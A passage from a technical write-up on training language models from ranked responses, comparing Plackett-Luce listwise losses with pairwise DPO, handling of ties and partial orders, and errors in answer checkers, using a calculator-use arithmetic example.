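These differences fade as training goes on, because both losses are close to the sum of $e^{-m}$ over all pairs once the margins are large. For our three responses, the listwise loss starts at 1.79 and the pair losses start at a total of 2.08. When NC leads TC by 2 and TC leads the wrong answer by 2, the listwise loss is 0.270 and the pair losses total 0.272.

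### Which pairs preserve the scores behind a ranking?

Statisticians have studied rank-breaking, which means splitting rankings into pairs, for a different purpose. They assume that a Plackett-Luce model produced many noisy rankings of the same items, and they want to recover the model's scores. Rank-breaking makes this faster, but some choices of pairs give wrong scores no matter how many rankings there are.

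Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, proved that a scheme works if and only if it gives equal weight to all comparisons between a given position and the positions below it. This weight can differ from one position to another, and a weight of zero leaves out all of a position's comparisons with lower ones.

Suppose that many judges rank our three responses, with noise, and that the true scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. Both gaps between neighbours should then be 0.5. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the pairs from each scheme would, with unlimited rankings, give:

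| Pairs taken from each ranking | Meets the condition | NC minus TC | TC minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Neighbouring positions only | no | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Best against all others | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best against worst | no | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| One random pair | yes, on average | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Pairing the best response with the worst fails because the third response's rank determines which two are compared. This method compares NC with TC only when a judge ranked the wrong answer between them, and those rankings aren't typical. Pairing neighbouring positions fails because it compares the winner with the runner-up and leaves out the response in last place.

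Fitting all the pairs from a ranking works even though the pairs aren't independent. *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) explains that fitting all pairs matches each item's average position to the position the model predicts, and the true scores satisfy this condition. The resulting estimates are less precise than those from the full listwise likelihood, which makes the best use of the data.

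That result requires full rankings, and sorting by category gives only ordered groups. In the running example, the groups contain three, two and three responses. Suppose that a full order exists behind them. All cross-category pairs then compare position 1 with positions 4 to 8 but skip positions 2 and 3, which breaks the condition. Khetan and Oh's remedy is to use only "separators", items that rank above or below every other item on the list. A response that shares its category with another can't be a separator. For a small example, suppose that each judge says only which of three responses is worst. Using both pairs from each such judgement gives gaps of 0.70 and 0.56 in place of 0.5 and 0.5. (The exact alternative adds up the probabilities of every full ranking that fits the groups, which *Mult-DPO* (2026) calls infeasible for recommendation data with even moderately large sets.)

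### Does this matter for a category ranking?

The theorem has little bearing here because it is about noisy rankings. Zhao and Xia also prove that the fitted scores are finite only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. Under a category ranking, no chain of wins leads from a lower category to a higher one, so there are no finite scores to recover, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer "best against all others" to "best against worst". The reason to avoid "best against worst" is still that it usually leaves out TC.

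Noise does, however, affect the choice between strategies. The earlier example had an unaided answer that is right 60% of the time, a calculator answer that is always right, and an abstention that ranks just above incorrect answers. If every list contains one of each, the listwise loss at the first step pushes the unaided answers by +0.07 on average and the calculator answers by +0.37. Without the abstention, the pushes are +0.10 and −0.10. Adding an abstention to every list therefore switches the favoured strategy from answering unaided to using the calculator, as it can with pairs.

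The listwise loss doesn't supply the missing tool cost either, since the list is the same for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

### Other losses computed on a list

A simpler loss keeps only the first choice, the best response against all the rest:

$$L_{\text{best}} = -\log \frac{e^{u_1}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{u_j}}.$$

In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a listwise loss to teach models to follow requirements such as tone and style. Each instruction had one good response and three bad ones, which were written for versions of the instruction with half of these requirements removed, all removed, or all reversed. With this stage of training alone, Qwen2.5-7B followed every requirement in 79.4% of prompts on the IFEval test, against 76.3% with one bad response per instruction. On the harder IFBench, the scores were 38.4% and 34.0%. These are single runs. The better version also had three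 times as many bad responses, so the results support using more of them but don't show whether one softmax is better than three separate pairs.

This loss has a serious flaw for a three-category ranking because it counts TC as just another loser. With implicit rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, it pushes TC down by 0.31 and the wrong answer by only 0.19. The higher the model already ranks TC, the harder the loss pushes it down. The loss suits data with one good category and several equally bad ones.

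In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose GraphDPO, which applies a similar choice to each response in turn, comparing it with all the responses ranked below it. TC is therefore the preferred response in its own comparison with the wrong answers.

Another family keeps the pairs but weights them. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, borrowed a loss from search engines, where the aim is to put the most relevant pages at the top. Each response has a quality label $\psi$ between 0 and 1 and a position $\tau$, its current place when the responses are sorted by implicit reward. The weight on a pair is

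$$\big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|.$$

The first factor is larger when the two responses' labels differ more, and the second is larger when swapping the responses would change the top of the list. Liu, Qin and colleagues object that Plackett-Luce ignores the label values, so it treats responses rated 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 exactly like responses rated 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49.

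That objection applies to category rankings too, but the proposed remedy, the lambda loss, isn't a good way to set a tool cost. With the utilities at $\alpha$ = 0.2 as labels (1 for NC, 0.8 for TC and 0 for incorrect), and a model that already ranks the three correctly, the weights are 0.138 for NC over TC, 0.140 for TC over incorrect and 0.721 for NC over incorrect. The utility gaps for the first two pairs are 0.2 and 0.8, but their weights are almost equal because the second factor favours the top of the list. That emphasis suits a page of search results, but plain utility gaps suit a language model better because it usually gives one answer.

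### Does listwise training beat pairs?

Training on all the pairs in a ranking, like training on the whole list, avoids the noisy updates and ignored responses that come from training on one sampled pair. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) makes the common argument that these two problems favor lists, but a fair test gives both methods the same responses and the same ranking.

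Liu, Qin and colleagues ran such a test with eight responses per prompt, sampled from a 770-million-parameter model. They had a reward model compare every pair, then trained with several losses. Plackett-Luce did no better than all pairs, while the lambda loss did best. Human raters choosing the best of three summaries picked the lambda version 40% of the time, the all-pairs version 19% and the Plackett-Luce version 16%, with ties making up the rest. On dialogue the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%. These models are old and small by current standards, and the rankings came from graded scores, which give the lambda loss information that a category ranking lacks.

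The worst-performing loss in that study trained each implicit reward to equal its response's label. The resulting model won only 49% of comparisons on summaries, as scored by the reward model, while the model trained on all pairs won 89%. This is probably because an implicit reward equals the score only up to a constant for each prompt, so the loss should fit the differences between responses to the same prompt.

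Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test on code in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. One program beats another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. Their method, POLPO, maximises the Plackett-Luce probability that all these comparisons hold at once. They compared it with ordinary DPO on all the same pairs, using eight fresh responses per prompt. The table shows the results of both direct tests in %. The 2024 study's figures are win rates from the language model judge.

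| Task | All pairs | Joint or listwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Liu, Qin and colleagues) | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| Dialogue (Liu, Qin and colleagues) | 44.8 | 43.3 |
| MBPP programs, 0.6B model (Yamashita and colleagues) | 39.7 | 44.7 |
| MBPP programs, 4B model | 66.3 | 67.9 |
| APPS programs, 1.5B model | 21.7 | 25.9 |
| Instructions, IFM5 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| Instructions, MulDimIF | 89.0 | 90.1 |

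The gain on code looks real for the smallest model, where it is about twice the spread between runs trained on pairs. The APPS result comes from one run. The joint loss made almost no difference on IFM5, and it isn't clear why it should help so much more with programs than with instructions. GraphDPO did about as well on code as training on all pairs, scoring 41.3% with the 0.6B model and 65.9% with the 4B model.

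In a control closer to a simple category ranking, Yamashita and colleagues kept the joint loss but ranked only complete successes above everything else. The 0.6B model then scored 39.9%, slightly below the 41.5% from ordinary reinforcement learning with the same pass-or-fail signal. The joint loss seems to help when the order has several levels, and a ranking with three categories has only one more level than pass or fail.

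In *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) used rankings that are fixed by construction, as category rankings are. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet add errors to a video caption one at a time, so each caption in the chain was worse than the one before. On their video test, Plackett-Luce training scored 7.67 out of 10 for relevance with one small model, against 7.57 for both DPO and a best-against-rest loss. With the other model, Plackett-Luce scored 7.46, DPO 7.33 and the best-against-rest loss 7.35. On the VDC benchmark, the second model did equally well with all three. Human raters preferred the Plackett-Luce captions to the DPO captions for 56% of 100 videos, a difference that could be due to chance.

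The DPO runs used only the top two captions in each chain, so their comparison with Plackett-Luce reflects both the loss and the amount of data. A fairer comparison used an all-pairs hinge loss, which penalises a pair only while the model has it in the wrong order. It scored 7.58 and 7.34 for relevance on the two models, below Plackett-Luce both times, but did slightly better on the order of events for the second model. Longer chains generally gave better results. Even with the listwise loss, Blume and colleagues had to add a fine-tuning term to keep the models from losing the ability to write captions.

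### What it costs

Almost all the computation goes into the log-probabilities. The trainer runs the model being trained forwards and backwards on each of eight responses, and the starting model forwards only. The starting model's values never change, so the trainer can compute them once in advance and store them. The loss is then arithmetic on eight numbers. Even POLPO's loss, which covers every full ranking that fits the known comparisons, added less than 0.1% to training time on code.

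A listwise loss therefore takes less computation than separately stored pairs, but it has no advantage over pairs grouped by prompt, as in InstructGPT. Rafailov and colleagues' published code already allows this grouping, since it takes one log-probability per response and a list of which responses to compare. Statisticians split rankings into pairs to save computation, but this saves little when scoring a response takes far more computation than comparing it with others.

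The main constraint is memory, because a straightforward implementation holds the intermediate values for all eight responses until the backward pass. This takes about four times as much memory as one pair of similar length. To avoid this, a trainer can first compute the eight implicit rewards without tracking gradients and use them to calculate how strongly the loss pushes each response's reward up or down. It can then run the backward pass one response at a time, weighting each by that amount. The update is the same, but the extra forward pass adds roughly a third to the trained model's computation.

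### When the list adds little

With two responses, the listwise loss is the DPO loss. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that a longer list carries more information than any single pair drawn from it. A developer who trains on one pair per prompt may therefore gain from training on the whole list, but would probably get much of the same gain from training on all of its pairs.

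The case for switching to a listwise loss is weaker if all cross-category pairs are already in use. A three-category ranking has only two boundaries, and most of the eight responses share a category with others. Plackett-Luce needs an order among those tied responses, which the ranking doesn't provide. Switching would most clearly weaken the push against using the calculator, but the developer can control that directly by weighting the pairs by their utility gaps. The listwise loss is most worth trying when the ranking has many levels, for example when correct answers are also ranked by the number of tool calls, and when training is short enough that the margins stay small.

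## How are ties and missing comparisons handled in the loss?

Sorting eight responses into three categories always produces ties, because at least one category holds three or more responses. For 235 × 48, the three-category ranking ties seven of the 28 pairs: three pairs of NC responses, one of TC responses and three of incorrect ones. A pairwise loss can skip these pairs, but a Plackett-Luce loss can't, because it needs a strict order from first place to last.

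Training should pull the scores of two responses in the same category together if they are equally good. If one may be better but nobody knows which, training should not try to change the gap between their scores. Responses 1 and 2 both reach 11,280 without the calculator, so they are equally good if only correctness and tool use matter. But if the developer also cares how clearly a response explains its working, and nobody has checked that, their order is unknown.

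### Skipping the pair or inventing an order

The common practice is to drop pairs without a clear winner. For example, the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses before DPO (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*). Dropping a pair is suitable when the order of its responses is unknown, because no term in the loss then depends directly on the gap between two NC responses. The gap can still change as a side effect of training on other pairs.

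Shuffling the responses within each category is the simplest way to get a strict order, but it adds a false signal. The table shows the first-step push on each response to the prompt 235 × 48. The columns for pairs show wins minus losses, and the last column leaves out the factor β.

| Responses | Pairs, none within a category | Pairs, shuffled categories | Plackett-Luce, shuffled categories |
|---|---|---|---|
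| Three NC | +5 each | +7, +5, +3 | +0.88, +0.73, +0.57 |
| Two TC | 0 each | +1, −1 | +0.37, +0.12 |
| Three incorrect | −5 each | −3, −5, −7 | −0.22, −0.72, −1.72 |

Plackett-Luce pushes one wrong answer down almost eight times as hard as another that is equally wrong. These differences average out if the trainer reshuffles tied answers on every pass over the data, but if it shuffles once and stores the result, the model trains on the same false labels every pass and can memorise them.

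A developer can also break ties by a further criterion, such as length. For 235 × 48, that adds seven pairs to the 21, and at the first step each new pair counts as much as a pair of NC over TC, so the criterion should reflect something the developer wants. Preferring TC responses with fewer calls makes sense because each call costs money or takes time. Preferring the shorter of two NC responses teaches the model to show less working, which may make it worse at arithmetic. Ranking wrong answers by length has no obvious purpose.

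### Adding up every order that fits

Ma, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference*, kept the Plackett-Luce model but removed the need for an order inside each group. For ordered groups $S_1 \succ \dots \succ S_M$, they add up the probabilities of all full orders that fit:

$$P(S_1 \succ \dots \succ S_M) = \sum_{\text{orders that fit}}\ \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{u_j}},$$

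where $u_k$ is the implicit reward of the response in position $k$ of that order.

If two NC responses each have weight $e^u = 2$ and rank above a lower group with total weight 1, a given one of them is chosen first with probability 2/5. The other is then chosen next with probability 2/3, so that order has probability 4/15. Both orders of the NC responses are consistent with the ranking, so the total probability is 8/15.

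The number of orders grows very quickly, but an integral gives the same answer. It uses the Gumbel form of Plackett-Luce, which sorts the responses by their noisy scores. Group $A$ ranks above group $B$ when the lowest noisy score in $A$ exceeds the highest in $B$. The highest noisy score in $B$ itself follows a Gumbel distribution, with location $u_B = \log\sum_{b\in B} e^{u_b}$. Suppose it equals $t$, and write $v = \exp(-e^{u_B-t})$ for the chance that it would have been lower. The noisy score of a response $a$ falls below $t$ with probability

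$$\exp(-e^{u_a-t}) = v^{\,e^{u_a-u_B}}.$$

The scores in $A$ are independent, so the chance that all of them exceed $t$ is the product of $1 - v^{e^{u_a-u_B}}$ over the group. Over repeated draws, $v$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Averaging therefore gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \int_0^1 \prod_{a\in A}\Big(1 - v^{\,e^{u_a-u_B}}\Big)\,dv.$$

In the example both exponents are 2, and the integral of $(1-v^2)^2$ is 1 − 2/3 + 1/5 = 8/15, as before.

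With more than two groups, the trainer multiplies the probabilities that each group ranks above all lower groups. The harder problem, 4,837 × 962, has two NC responses, three TC responses and three incorrect ones. If all scores are equal, the NC responses take the top two places with probability 1/28, and the TC responses then rank above the incorrect ones with probability 1/20. The product is 1/560, which matches a direct count, since 72 of the 40,320 possible orders fit the ranking.

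The sum also splits into one part per group, and the bottom group needs none, so the harder sum takes only 2! + 3! = 8 terms. With 20 responses in an upper group, however, the sum has more than 10¹⁸ terms. The cost of the integral grows roughly with the cube of the group size for a fixed accuracy. For eight samples, either method costs almost nothing next to running the language model. In PyTorch, the integral can look like this:

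```python
def log_p_above(top, rest, n=10_000):
    v = (torch.arange(n) + 0.5) / n
    w = torch.exp(top - torch.logsumexp(rest, dim=0))
    return (1 - v[:, None] ** w).prod(dim=1).mean().log()

loss = -log_p_above(nc, torch.cat([tc, wrong])) - log_p_above(tc, wrong)
```

`nc`, `tc` and `wrong` hold the implicit rewards of the responses in each category, and the trainer should skip any empty category. The simple version loses accuracy when margins are very large. Ma and colleagues also used 10,000 points, but they changed variables and multiplied in log space to reduce rounding errors.

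At the first step, the ordered-groups loss pushes each response by the average over the orders that fit the ranking: +0.72 for NC, +0.24 for TC and −0.88 for incorrect responses to 235 × 48. Reshuffling on every pass gives the same averages at that point, but the two treatments differ later. Suppose two NC responses are far above everything else and 2 apart from each other. The ordered-groups loss is then close to zero and leaves them where they are, while reshuffling still pulls them together with a force of 0.38 (again leaving out β).

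Ma and colleagues tested whether the exact likelihood beats a plain loss on all cross-category pairs. They used document tagging, where the relevant labels form one group ranked above all the others. The scores are the percentage of a small neural network's top five labels that were relevant.

| Dataset | Relevant labels per document | Ordered groups | All cross-group pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurlex-4K | 5.3 | 51.8 | 52.6 |
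| Wiki10-31K | 18.6 | 63.0 | 57.0 |
| Delicious-1K | 19.0 | 56.6 | 53.6 |
| Delicious-200K | 75.5 | 39.2 | 36.9 |

The likelihood helped when the upper group was large, but pairwise comparisons did slightly better when it was small, as it is with eight samples. A computational shortcut gives each relevant label its own softmax against all labels, including the other relevant ones, so members of the upper group compete with each other. This shortcut did much worse on Eurlex-4K, at 41.4%.

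### Categories that the criteria leave unordered

The same likelihood applies when a developer doesn't set a tool cost. The ranking then has NC at the top, TC and NW together in an unordered middle group, and TW at the bottom. For 235 × 48, these groups contain 3, 4 and 1 responses, and the ranking has probability 1/280 if all eight responses have equal scores.

This doesn't fix the problem that leaving TC and NW incomparable removes the only comparison that ranks a calculator response above one without the calculator. With one response from each category, the first-step pushes are +0.75 for NC, +0.17 for both TC and NW, and −1.08 for TW, which gives the two calculator responses a total of −0.92. The loss never pushes towards the calculator at the first step, whatever the mix of samples.

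Some partial orders don't form ordered groups at all. If a correct answer after one call beats a correct answer after two, and both are incomparable with NW, no division into groups contains all this information and nothing more. A trainer can still find the exact probability by working through the possible sets of remaining responses. For a set $R$,

$$f(R) = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top}(R)} \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j\in R} e^{u_j}}\; f(R\setminus\{i\}), \qquad f(\varnothing) = 1,$$

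where top($R$) contains the responses that no other response in $R$ beats. Eight responses have at most 256 such sets. With one NC, the two kinds of TC, one NW and one TW at equal scores, 3 of the 120 orders fit, so the probability is 1/40. This is the quantity that POLPO, the method for ranking programs by the tests they pass, maximises.

For long lists, Ma and colleagues point to a method by Khetan and Oh that extracts as many ordered groups as possible from the known comparisons and discards some of the rest. A pairwise loss works with any partial order without this extraction, but loses some statistical efficiency.

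### Using a tied pair in both directions

If two responses really are equally good, ordinary DPO can use the pair twice, once with each response as the winner, or pick a winner at random on every pass. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, write the average loss of such a pair as

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \frac{dL_{\text{tie}}}{dm} = \tfrac12\tanh\!\Big(\frac m2\Big).$$

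DPO pushes harder on pairs that the model has in the wrong order, so the two labels cancel only when the margin is zero. At a margin of 2, the label that agrees with the model pushes the margin up with a force of 0.12 and the opposite label pushes it down with a force of 0.88, for an average downward pull of 0.38. The margin is zero at the first step, so two-way ties have no effect then and leave the initial balance between categories unchanged.

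A tie makes the two responses' implicit rewards equal, but not their probabilities. If response 1 was twenty times as likely as response 2 under the starting model, the ideal DPO model keeps that ratio, so ties keep the model close to its starting point.

They can also stop it from learning the wrong lesson. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove for a simplified class of models that DPO learns to rely on features that merely accompany the better response, and that more data of the same kind doesn't help. Adding tied pairs that differ in those features reduces the reliance. In one test, Llama-3.2-1B had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which was better, but in training irrelevant details such as the street number correlated almost perfectly with quality. The team's summary,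 *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, reports these accuracies (in %):

| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| Plus 30% ties, large irrelevant differences | 92 | 83 | 87 |
| Plus 30% ties, small irrelevant differences | 91 | 82 | 77 |

The runs with ties used more data, but that can't explain the gap between the last two rows, which had equal amounts.

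Length plays a similar role in tool-use data. NC responses are usually longer than calculator calls, so pairs of NC over TC can teach the model to prefer long responses. Training on two NC responses of different lengths, with each preferred once, would work against this, and eight samples often contain such a pair. No published experiment has tested this for tool use. If there are too many ties to train on, *Selective Tie Learning* suggests keeping those with the largest margins after an initial DPO run, since training on a tie changes nothing if the model already has no preference between the two responses.

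### Giving ties their own probability

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie. Two extensions, one from the 1960s and one from 1970, add that outcome, and Chen and colleagues built a version of DPO on each.

The Rao-Kupper model assumes that a judge can't detect small differences. The better response wins only if the noisy difference exceeds a threshold $\kappa$, and anything smaller is a tie:

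$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(m-\kappa), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\kappa}-1)\,\sigma(m-\kappa)\,\sigma(-m-\kappa).$$

The Davidson model instead makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. With a parameter $\delta$ for how common ties are,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{m/2}}{e^{m/2}+e^{-m/2}+\delta}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\delta}{e^{m/2}+e^{-m/2}+\delta}.$$

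When there is no tie, the odds of winning are $e^m$, exactly as in Bradley-Terry. The Rao-Kupper model doesn't have this property.

DPO-RK and DPO-D take the negative logarithm of these probabilities, with $m$ as the usual difference in implicit rewards:

| | Clear preference | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-RK | −log σ(m − κ) | −log σ(m − κ) − log σ(−m − κ) − log(e^{2κ} − 1) |
| DPO-D | log(1 + e^{−m} + δe^{−m/2}) | log(e^{m/2} + e^{−m/2} + δ) − log δ |

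For clear preferences, DPO-RK is DPO with a constant offset. Its tie loss, apart from the constant, is an ordinary pair used in both directions with that offset. The DPO-D tie loss turns into the two-way DPO loss as $\delta$ approaches zero, again apart from a constant. So the new losses mainly change how hard a tie pulls compared with a clear preference. Chen and colleagues set $\kappa$ = log 3 and $\delta$ = 2, which makes two equal responses tie half the time. The forces at three margins are then:

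| Margin | Clear preference: DPO | DPO-RK | DPO-D | Tie: two-way DPO | DPO-RK | DPO-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.32 |

Training increases the margin between two responses when one is clearly preferred and shrinks it when they tie. Neither loss stops the margin between NC and TC from growing, because NC is still preferred in every comparison between them.

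With category labels, the developer should fix $\kappa$ or $\delta$ in advance. *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010), a paper on search ranking, estimated the Rao-Kupper threshold from the data along with the scores. That works for noisy judgements, but if responses in the same category always tie and responses in different categories never do, the best-fitting threshold is infinite.

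### What tied pairs did in experiments

Chen and colleagues tested translation from Chinese and French into English with a 7-billion-parameter model. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair, so half of the data were ties. For summaries, they used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and treated the pair with the smallest DPO margin for each prompt as tied, which made about 15% of the data ties.

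In plain DPO, each tied pair still had a fixed winner, either the slightly higher-scoring translation or the summary that the dataset already marked as better. Adding these pairs worsened results on all three tasks at nearly every level of drift from the starting model. DPO-RK and DPO-D, trained on the same pairs with the ties marked, performed about as well as DPO trained only on clear pairs, and drifted less.

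The margins on new Chinese sentences show part of the reason. The table gives the mean and standard deviation at β = 0.1.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, with ties | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| DPO-RK, with ties | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| DPO-D, with ties | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

After training on clear pairs alone, the model strongly preferred one of two nearly equal translations, with no consistent pattern in which one it preferred. Dropping ties leaves the gap between equal responses out of the loss, so training doesn't keep that gap small. Including ties keeps it small but also reduces the margins on the clear pairs.

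Two differences may explain why ties harmed plain DPO but did not lower performance on ordinary test questions in the hotel experiment. The hotel experiment gave ties random labels instead of fixed winners, and it measured which option the model chose, not the quality of its writing.

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, derived the Rao-Kupper loss separately and tested it on chat data. They point out that a widely used dataset names a winner even in some pairs of responses that GPT-4 scored equally. With 20,000 training pairs, of which 0 to 30% were ties, Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B both predicted preferences more accurately when trained with this loss than with DPO. The loss also beat DPO on data without ties, so some of the gain must come from the offset rather than the ties.

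The test closest to a category ranking used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. According to Chen's conference slides, a tied pair consisted of two random responses to a question that the model had answered correctly in all eight samples. Such questions give no ordinary preference pairs. The starting model, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 70.9%. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that the new losses improved on DPO in mathematical reasoning. In the slides, Chen attributes the improvement to the model keeping more of the answers it already had right.

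In another translation test, the tied pairs were translations that different quality metrics ranked in opposite orders. By the definitions used so far, those pairs are incomparable, not tied, but treating them as ties improved the results on every metric. This is probably because the metrics are all meant to measure the same thing, so translations they rank in opposite orders tend to be close in quality. The conflict between TC and NW is different because one answer is right and the other is wrong.

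### Tied winners in a list

Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, extend the Davidson model to choices among more than two items. The outcome can be any non-empty set $T$ of joint winners. If $T$ has $t$ members, its probability is proportional to

$$\delta_t \Big(\prod_{i\in T} e^{u_i}\Big)^{1/t}.$$

The parameter $\delta_t$ sets how common ties among $t$ items are, with $\delta_1 = 1$. Three items have seven possible outcomes: three single winners, three two-way ties and one three-way tie. Eight items have 255, which is still easy to compute. The model ranks a whole list in stages, as Plackett-Luce does, choosing one winner or a set of tied winners from the remaining items at each stage. For 235 × 48, the three NC responses tie for first among all eight, then the two TC responses tie for first among the remaining five, and the three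 incorrect responses tie for last.

Each stage awards one win, which joint winners share. An outright winner gets a full win, and each of three joint winners gets a third. That is sensible for a tournament, but it causes a problem here. At equal scores, each joint winner among $r$ remaining responses gets a push of $1/t - 1/r$, and each loser gets $-1/r$, whatever the values of $\delta$. The total first-step pushes on calculator responses are:

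| Sum | Ordered groups | Davidson-Luce |
|---|---|---|
| 235 × 48 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| 4,837 × 962 | +1.05 | +0.13 |
| 15 × 12 | −0.94 | +0.08 |

The ordered-groups loss pushes the model towards the calculator only on the hard sum. Davidson-Luce pushes it slightly towards the calculator on all three sums, because the NC responses share a single win whether there are two of them or five. The number of NC responses is the main sign that a question is easy, and sharing the win largely cancels that sign. Tied pairs are therefore the better choice for a developer who wants true ties in the loss, because they leave the counts of clear wins intact.

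Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues found in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) that the choice of method mattered less when ranking whole models. They applied 72 methods, including Plackett-Luce and Davidson-Luce, to 20 models' correct and incorrect answers to competition mathematics questions. With 80 attempts per question, most methods ranked the models in almost the same order as plain accuracy did. But they were estimating one overall score per model, whereas a training loss has to teach different behaviour on easy and hard sums.

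### Which reading suits which category

Two NC responses are the best candidates for a true tie, especially if they differ mainly in length or wording, but not if the category hides differences that matter. For example, a response can reach 11,280 through two errors that cancel, and a tie would keep the model from learning to prefer a response with sound working. If the working matters but the checker evaluates only the final answer, treating the order as unknown is safer.

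The same goes for TC responses with equal numbers of calls. If the numbers differ and calls are expensive, the developer can rank them.

For incorrect responses, treating the order as unknown is a better default than treating it as a tie. The three-category ranking merges NW and TW because there are arguments for both orders, not because the two are equally good. A tie between responses 6 and 8 would also affect the decision to call the calculator. If training had taught the model to call it less often, the tie would push the model back towards calling it as often as it did before training.

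TC (a right answer with the calculator) and NW (a wrong answer without it) should never be treated as a tie. Training on responses 4 and 6 in both directions, with each preferred once, would teach the model to keep its starting odds between the two.

For most datasets with eight samples per prompt, a reasonable start is to compute the loss on all cross-category pairs and leave out same-category pairs. The ties most worth adding are pairs of NC responses, particularly from prompts where all eight samples are NC. A small share of ties can be enough, since 10% substantially reduced the reliance on irrelevant features in the tie-training experiments.

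## What happens when the correctness labels are wrong?

Tool use is recorded, so only a wrong correctness label can put a response in the wrong category. This can happen in four ways for the problem 235 × 48, whose correct answer is 11,280.

A checker may reject a right answer because of its form, such as "11280." with a full stop, or it may accept a wrong one. The reference answer may also be wrong. If the answer key has 11,240, response 7 becomes the only correct response and is preferred to the other seven. Five of those seven pairs are inverted, so the chosen response is actually worse, and the other two each compare equally wrong answers.

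Finally, a response may be right by luck. If a model knows 20% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, it gets about another 20% right, so half of its correct answers are guesses. Labeling those guesses correct is accurate if only the final answer counts. But Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of imperfect checkers in reinforcement learning, that such labels are errors if the developer wants sound reasoning.

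### How often are checkers wrong?

Rule-based checkers extract the final answer and compare it with the reference. They mostly err by rejecting right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three of them on questions from many subjects. Between 98% and 100% of the answers they accepted were right, but they accepted only 35% to 58% of the right answers. *TinyV* (2025) traces most such rejections to differences in language, formatting and notation.

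Many labeling errors have trivial causes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four common mathematics checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. With one library's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

One of the four checkers also accepted every answer that was off by one when the true answer was 10,000 or more, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. For 235 × 48 = 11,280, it would accept 11,281. For 4,837 × 962 = 4,653,194, it would accept anything within 465, so an answer worked out without the calculator would pass if a dropped carry made it off by 100. Mistyping a digit in the calculator call changes the product by at least 962, so that answer would fail. On this problem, almost all the wrong answers the checker accepted would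 be ones worked out without the calculator.

Judge models vary more. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that on the 500 problems of MATH-500, one judge accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 right ones. The share of wrong answers it accepted and the share of right answers it rejected add up to at least 96%, however many answers were right, so it did hardly better than chance. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers on the same test and rejected 52 right ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges also erred mostly by accepting wrong answers, which made up 60% to 65% of their errors.

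Some judges are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of legal answers rejected 15% of the answers that human raters considered correct and accepted 3% of those they considered incorrect. But judges can be very accurate when answers are easy to check. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a GPT-5 judge agreed with exact matching on 99.31% of the whole-number answers that rules could extract. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge agreed with a human annotator on at least 98% of factual questions.

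A checker's average error rate can hide a higher rate on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without reference answers that rejected 49% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. It accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model but 83% from a strong one. A developer who measures a checker once, on easy questions or an older model's answers, may therefore badly underestimate its errors.

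### How label errors become inverted pairs

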